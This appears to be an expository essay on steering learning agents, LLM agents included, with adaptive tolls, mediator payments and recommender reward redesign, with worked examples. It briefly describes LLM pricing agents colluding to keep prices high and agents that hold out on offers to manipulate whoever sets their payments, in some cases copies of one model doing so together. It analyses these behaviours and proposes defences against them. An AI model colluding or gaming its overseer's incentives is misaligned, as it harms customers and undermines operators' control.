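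The change has to affect what the agents expect to gain, and an instruction may not do this. Fish and colleagues told pricing agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a price war less of a deterrent, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests such a change more directly, by having expected legal damages reduce the agents' payoffs.

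Finally, the examiner needs a statement of what the designers wanted, preferably written before the system was deployed. The GPU alliance described earlier was a success if the goal was to finish as many jobs as possible, but a failure if the goal was equal access. Sellers who use pricing agents may have got exactly the profits they asked for, so a regulator has to supply a different standard, such as customer welfare. The examiner must then measure that standard directly. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, the examiner would want to know how many customers bought nothing, which neither firm's sales record shows.

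## Can agents already at work be steered?

If an audit reveals an unwanted objective, the operator may be unable to replace the agents, especially if they belong to other people, but can often change what they pay or earn. Changing incentives at this stage is harder than designing them in advance, because the agents are already adapting to one another and the operator may know little about their payoffs.

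### Tolls that follow the traffic

To set a fixed toll, an operator has to work out the best traffic pattern beforehand. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, start from whatever traffic there is. At each step the operator estimates the delay that one more driver adds to everyone else on a road, and moves the toll part of the way towards it:

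new toll = (1 − β) × old toll + β × x c′(x).

Here x is the road's current traffic, c′(x) is the rate at which its delay changes with traffic, and β is between 0 and 1. The operator has to count cars and know how delay responds to traffic, but does not need to know how drivers learn.

On Pigou's two roads, a toll worth p hours leaves a share 1 − p of drivers on the congestible road. One more driver there delays the others by a total of 1 − p hours. The table shows what happens when β is 0.2 and drivers settle between updates.

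| Updates so far | Toll (hours) | Share on the congestible road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 80% | 50.4 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 68% | 46.9 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 61% | 45.7 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 56% | 45.3 |

The toll approaches half an hour and the average trip approaches 45 minutes, the lowest possible. If β were 1, the toll would alternate between zero and a full hour. The drivers would all take one road, then all take the other, and every trip would take an hour.

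The toll stops changing only when it equals the delay that drivers impose on others. This is the marginal-cost toll described earlier, so if the drivers have also settled, total travel time is at its minimum. To prove that tolls and traffic reach this point, Maheshwari and colleagues assume that both adjust in ever smaller steps, and that the toll's steps shrink faster. For example, at step k, drivers might move a fraction k^−0.6 of the way and the toll a fraction k^−0.9. At step 100, drivers would move 6.3% of the way and the toll 1.6%. The toll eventually changes so slowly compared with traffic that drivers have almost settled before it moves much.

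Drivers must also be able to reach equilibrium under any fixed toll, so the proof doesn't apply to the LLM agents that stayed on a jammed road for 100 rounds. For general road networks, the proof covers only tolls that start close to the right ones, and it requires that drivers use every cheapest route. Convergence from any starting point is guaranteed for a class of games with quadratic costs, under further conditions. One condition is that the agents' game has an exact potential with a single bowl-shaped minimum.

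A more obvious method is to adjust tolls in small steps that reduce total travel time, but it can get stuck. Suppose two identical roads have tolls that differ by more than an hour, and everyone takes the cheaper one. A small change in either toll wouldn't make anyone switch roads, so total travel time would stay the same and the operator would see no reason to change the tolls. The rule based on delays would bring both tolls to half an hour.

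These are theorems, not results from real roads. An earlier paper, *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), models travellers who arrive and leave at random on parallel roads. In that model, traffic and tolls end up near the optimum.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

A toll has to stay in force, but some groups need only a push from one equilibrium to a better one. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches agents play the same game many times and can pay them. The only assumption about the agents is that they are no-regret learners, which means their average regret per round falls towards zero. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round.

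In the earlier investment game, two players earn 4 each if both invest, a lone investor loses 6, and a player who holds back gets 0. Suppose both are holding back. The mediator promises to cover a lone investor's loss and to add 0.1 for anyone who invests. Investing now pays 4.1 if the other player invests and 0.1 if not, so it is always better than holding back. The payments change the potential from 6 to 0 when neither player invests and from 4 to 4.2 when both do, and joint investment becomes its only peak. Once both invest, the mediator has no losses to cover and pays each player only the 0.1.

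The general scheme works the same way. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays an agent 1 for playing its part in the target equilibrium when another agent doesn't, plus a small bonus α whenever it plays its part. An agent that departs from the target then earns at least α less than it would have by playing its part, so an agent with total regret R can depart at most R/α times.

Suppose two agents each have regret of at most √T after T rounds. Over a million rounds, a bonus of 0.03 limits each agent to about 33,000 departures. The mediator pays each agent at most 30,000 in bonuses and 33,000 in compensation, or about 0.06 per round. Over 100 million rounds, a bonus of 0.01 limits each agent to a million departures and the payments to each agent to 0.02 per round. Total payments keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

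A fixed total budget is not always enough to steer no-regret learners. Agents could return to their old equilibrium whenever the current payments allow it, and make the mediator pay whenever the payments don't. The budget would eventually run out while the agents' regret stayed within the limit. This is a worst case, and real agents might well stay at a better equilibrium after reaching it.

The mediator must know the agents' payoffs and a limit on their regret, and must see what every agent chose. When agents move in sequence and the mediator sees only the moves they actually make, no fixed cap on individual payments works in every game. Some situations arise so rarely that only a very large promised payment would affect anyone's plans. Average payments can still shrink if the cap rises with the number of rounds.

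The target also has to be an equilibrium already. Two silent prisoners would each gain 3 by confessing alone, so a mediator would have to keep paying each of them at least 3 per round to stay silent. Cheap steering can move a group away from a poor local maximum of its potential, but changing the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma requires a lasting change in payoffs.

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

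*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a payer can learn agents' payoffs from how they respond to payments. With a single agent, the payer lowers the payment for the option the agent chose in each round, relative to the others. The agent moves towards options that have become better paid, until the average payments offset the differences in its own payoffs. If option A is worth 0.3 more to the agent than option B, the average payment for B ends up about 0.3 higher. With several agents, the payer uses signals and large payments to hold the others to fixed choices while measuring one agent's payoffs.

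This reveals only the differences between an agent's own options. The payer can therefore find the group's potential, if it has one, but needs other evidence to tell whether raising the potential would help anyone.

Learning a whole game also takes a long time. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method that needs a number of rounds proportional to Mn³/ε², where n is the number of agents, M is the number of combinations of their choices and ε is the error. Ignoring constants, ten agents with ten choices each and an error of 0.1 would require around 10¹⁵ rounds, and the proven lower limit is around 10¹⁰. Steering may not require learning the whole game, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues left that question open.

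Yorulmaz and Başar also combined learning with steering for a mediator who sees only the outcome of each round. Their bound on the average payment shrinks with the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 256 times as many rounds.

### Redesigning rewards for creators

Recommendation platforms already set the incentives for a large population of creators who keep adapting. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) models creators who choose what to make and a platform that rewards them.

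In a small version of their main example, 11 of 20 viewers want football videos and the other nine each want a different hobby. Ten creators pick one topic each, and each viewer watches one video. If the platform pays by views, ten football creators earn 1.1 each, and any of them would earn only 1 by switching to a hobby. They all make football videos, and nine viewers get nothing they want. The potential is about 32 in this case, with 11 viewers satisfied, and 20 when the creators cover all ten topics, with all 20 viewers satisfied.

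Yao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every reward rule in a broad class, including paying by views or engagement. Under these rules, better content earns more, and total rewards never fall when a creator improves. In examples like this one, if there are many creators and viewers pay attention only to the top K items, welfare at equilibrium is at most about K/(K + 1) of the maximum possible.

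Their alternative lowers a creator's reward when others serve the same viewers well. If only the top item matters, the best-matched creator earns the gap between its match and the runner-up's. A lone football creator would earn 11, but two equally good ones would earn nothing, so the other creators do better by covering hobbies. This is the difference reward described earlier, calculated for each viewer, and it makes the potential equal to the viewers' total benefit minus the creators' costs. In other examples, creators can still get stuck at a local peak. The tests were simulations, and the rule depends on the platform correctly measuring what viewers value.

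In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a three-week live test of a related method on a leading short-video platform. The method gives more weight to groups of users whose satisfaction is low. The treatment and control groups each contained 3% of creators and 3% of users, and users saw only videos from creators in their own group. Normally the platform shows a new video only to users for whom it ranks in the top 1% for relevance. In the treatment group, the method loosened this limit for poorly served users.

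Likes per view rose by 1.13%, views of new videos by 0.76%, and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%. Smaller user groups mostly gained more likes per view than the largest ones. These gains are small but statistically significant, and keeping the two groups separate strengthened the design.

These results are weak evidence of steering. The platform changed which videos people saw but not what creators earned, so likes could have risen even if no creator had changed their behaviour. Activity among popular creators was 0.2% lower than in the control group in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third, which may be the start of a response. Yao and colleagues suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to react.

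### Acting on a wrong estimate

Adaptive tolls correct a wrong forecast of traffic, but not a wrong estimate of what drivers' time is worth. If the estimate is too low, too many drivers stay on Pigou's congestible road, as with the earlier toll, and the operator can't see the error in its own calculations.

The best reply is to experiment. Suppose the operator raises the toll by its estimate of what six minutes are worth to drivers, and expects 10% of them to leave the road. If only 5% leave, drivers' time is worth twice the estimate. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates such experiments with charges based on the latest estimate. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that a planner can learn only from incentives to which agents respond smoothly. An agent already at the limit of its range reveals little, because a new charge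 may not change its behaviour.

Experiments of this kind can't correct a mistaken measure of welfare. If a platform uses likes to measure satisfaction, creators' responses show only what earns likes. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) found that competition serves users well when rewards match what users value, but left open what happens when rewards don't match those values.

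### Agents that anticipate the steerer

An agent that knows its behaviour affects future payments may change that behaviour to raise them. Suppose it would do a task for 0.2 but refuses every offer below 0.5, and the operator raises the offer by 0.01 after each refusal. While it waits, the agent gives up a total of 4.35 in pay above its 0.2 minimum. It then earns 0.3 above that minimum each round and recovers the loss in 15 rounds.

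The theorems on steering assume no-regret learners, which can refuse worthwhile offers only to a limited extent before they build up too much regret. But a no-regret learner judges its choices as if they had no effect on future payments. A more sophisticated agent could earn more by refusing worthwhile offers now, despite the regret, to get better ones later.

Even ordinary learners can delay the process. If an agent has earned 1,000 units more than any single fixed choice would have, it can ignore its incentives for about 1,000 rounds and still count as a no-regret learner. To prevent this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues send an agent a special signal while they measure its payoffs, and assume that agents have low regret under each signal separately. However, an agent trying to manipulate the payer has no reason to keep its regret low under each signal.

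A better defence is to base each agent's payment on how other, similar agents responded, which removes its reason to hold out. This works best with many independent agents. Copies of one model might all hold out without any agreement, and a single owner might control many agents.

Owners can also let their learning agents pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) examines when no owner would gain by starting such payments. A competitor could outbid a steerer who ignored these payments.

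### Harm that moves elsewhere

The toll on Pigou's road sends half the drivers to the other one. If that road runs past houses, and each driver on it does harm worth more than half an hour of travel, the toll does more harm than good overall, even though the operator would still record trips 15 minutes shorter. The same can happen inside a market, as when Pinter's charge on device makers weakened a sector that was restraining another. It can also happen over time. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) found that more accurate recommendations please users immediately but reduce creators' motivation to produce, which may leave users worse off later.

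Defenders of steering can answer that the operator should charge for these harms too. A second toll on the road past the houses would solve the first problem. But to find such harms, the operator has to look beyond the data it uses to set the charges, and the people harmed may need a way to report them.

### Who chooses the target

Such payments can steer players towards any equilibrium, including a bad one. In the investment game, a competitor could offer each player 0.1 for holding back, plus 4 if the other invests. Each player would then earn more by holding back, whatever the other did. Once both held back, the competitor would pay each player 0.1 per round, and each would be missing out on 4. In one proof, Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a mediator whose goal is to minimise the players' welfare.

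Well-meaning operators also have to choose among targets. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that the incentives that produce the most cooperation, or cost the institution least, generally differ from those that maximise total payoffs minus the institution's spending. In the simulated economy of *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a tax planner is scored on equality multiplied by productivity. A rival method that aimed to increase equality scored worse because production fell, though someone who cared mainly about equality might still prefer it.

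The strongest defence of steering is that leaving incentives alone isn't neutral, because a platform that pays by views has already chosen a target, perhaps without noticing. The platform could publish its target and payment rules so that others can object. An operator can also accept limits on what it may do to the agents. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026), for instance, the regulator can only move money between agents and must leave each of them willing to take part. These limits protect the agents from the regulator but don't protect outsiders.

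### A trial that could settle it

A good place for a field trial would be a computing service where LLM agents from many owners buy time on shared machines. The operator could divide the service into several dozen separate pools and randomly assign each to fixed prices, charges that adapt to congestion, or charges that vary as much but independently of congestion. Before starting, it would publish its goals and how it will measure them, including the effects on people who own none of the agents.

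The operator should steer some pools towards a different, harmless target, such as running more jobs at night. If each set of pools moved towards its own target, a general improvement in the agents could not explain the result. The operator should also tell owners in some pools exactly how it updates the charges, to see whether they exploit the rule. The trial would have to last long enough for owners to replace their agents with newer models, and include a sudden change in demand.

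At the end, the operator would briefly put all the pools under the same prices. If agents in the steered pools still made better choices at first, that would show that their behaviour had changed and that the gains had not come only from the new rules. The short-video platform could run the same check by showing videos from both groups of creators to new users under its old matching rule. Steering would pass a demanding test if waiting times in the steered pools fell close to the lowest achievable level and stayed there after the owners had learned the rule, and if any harm to outsiders did not outweigh the gain.
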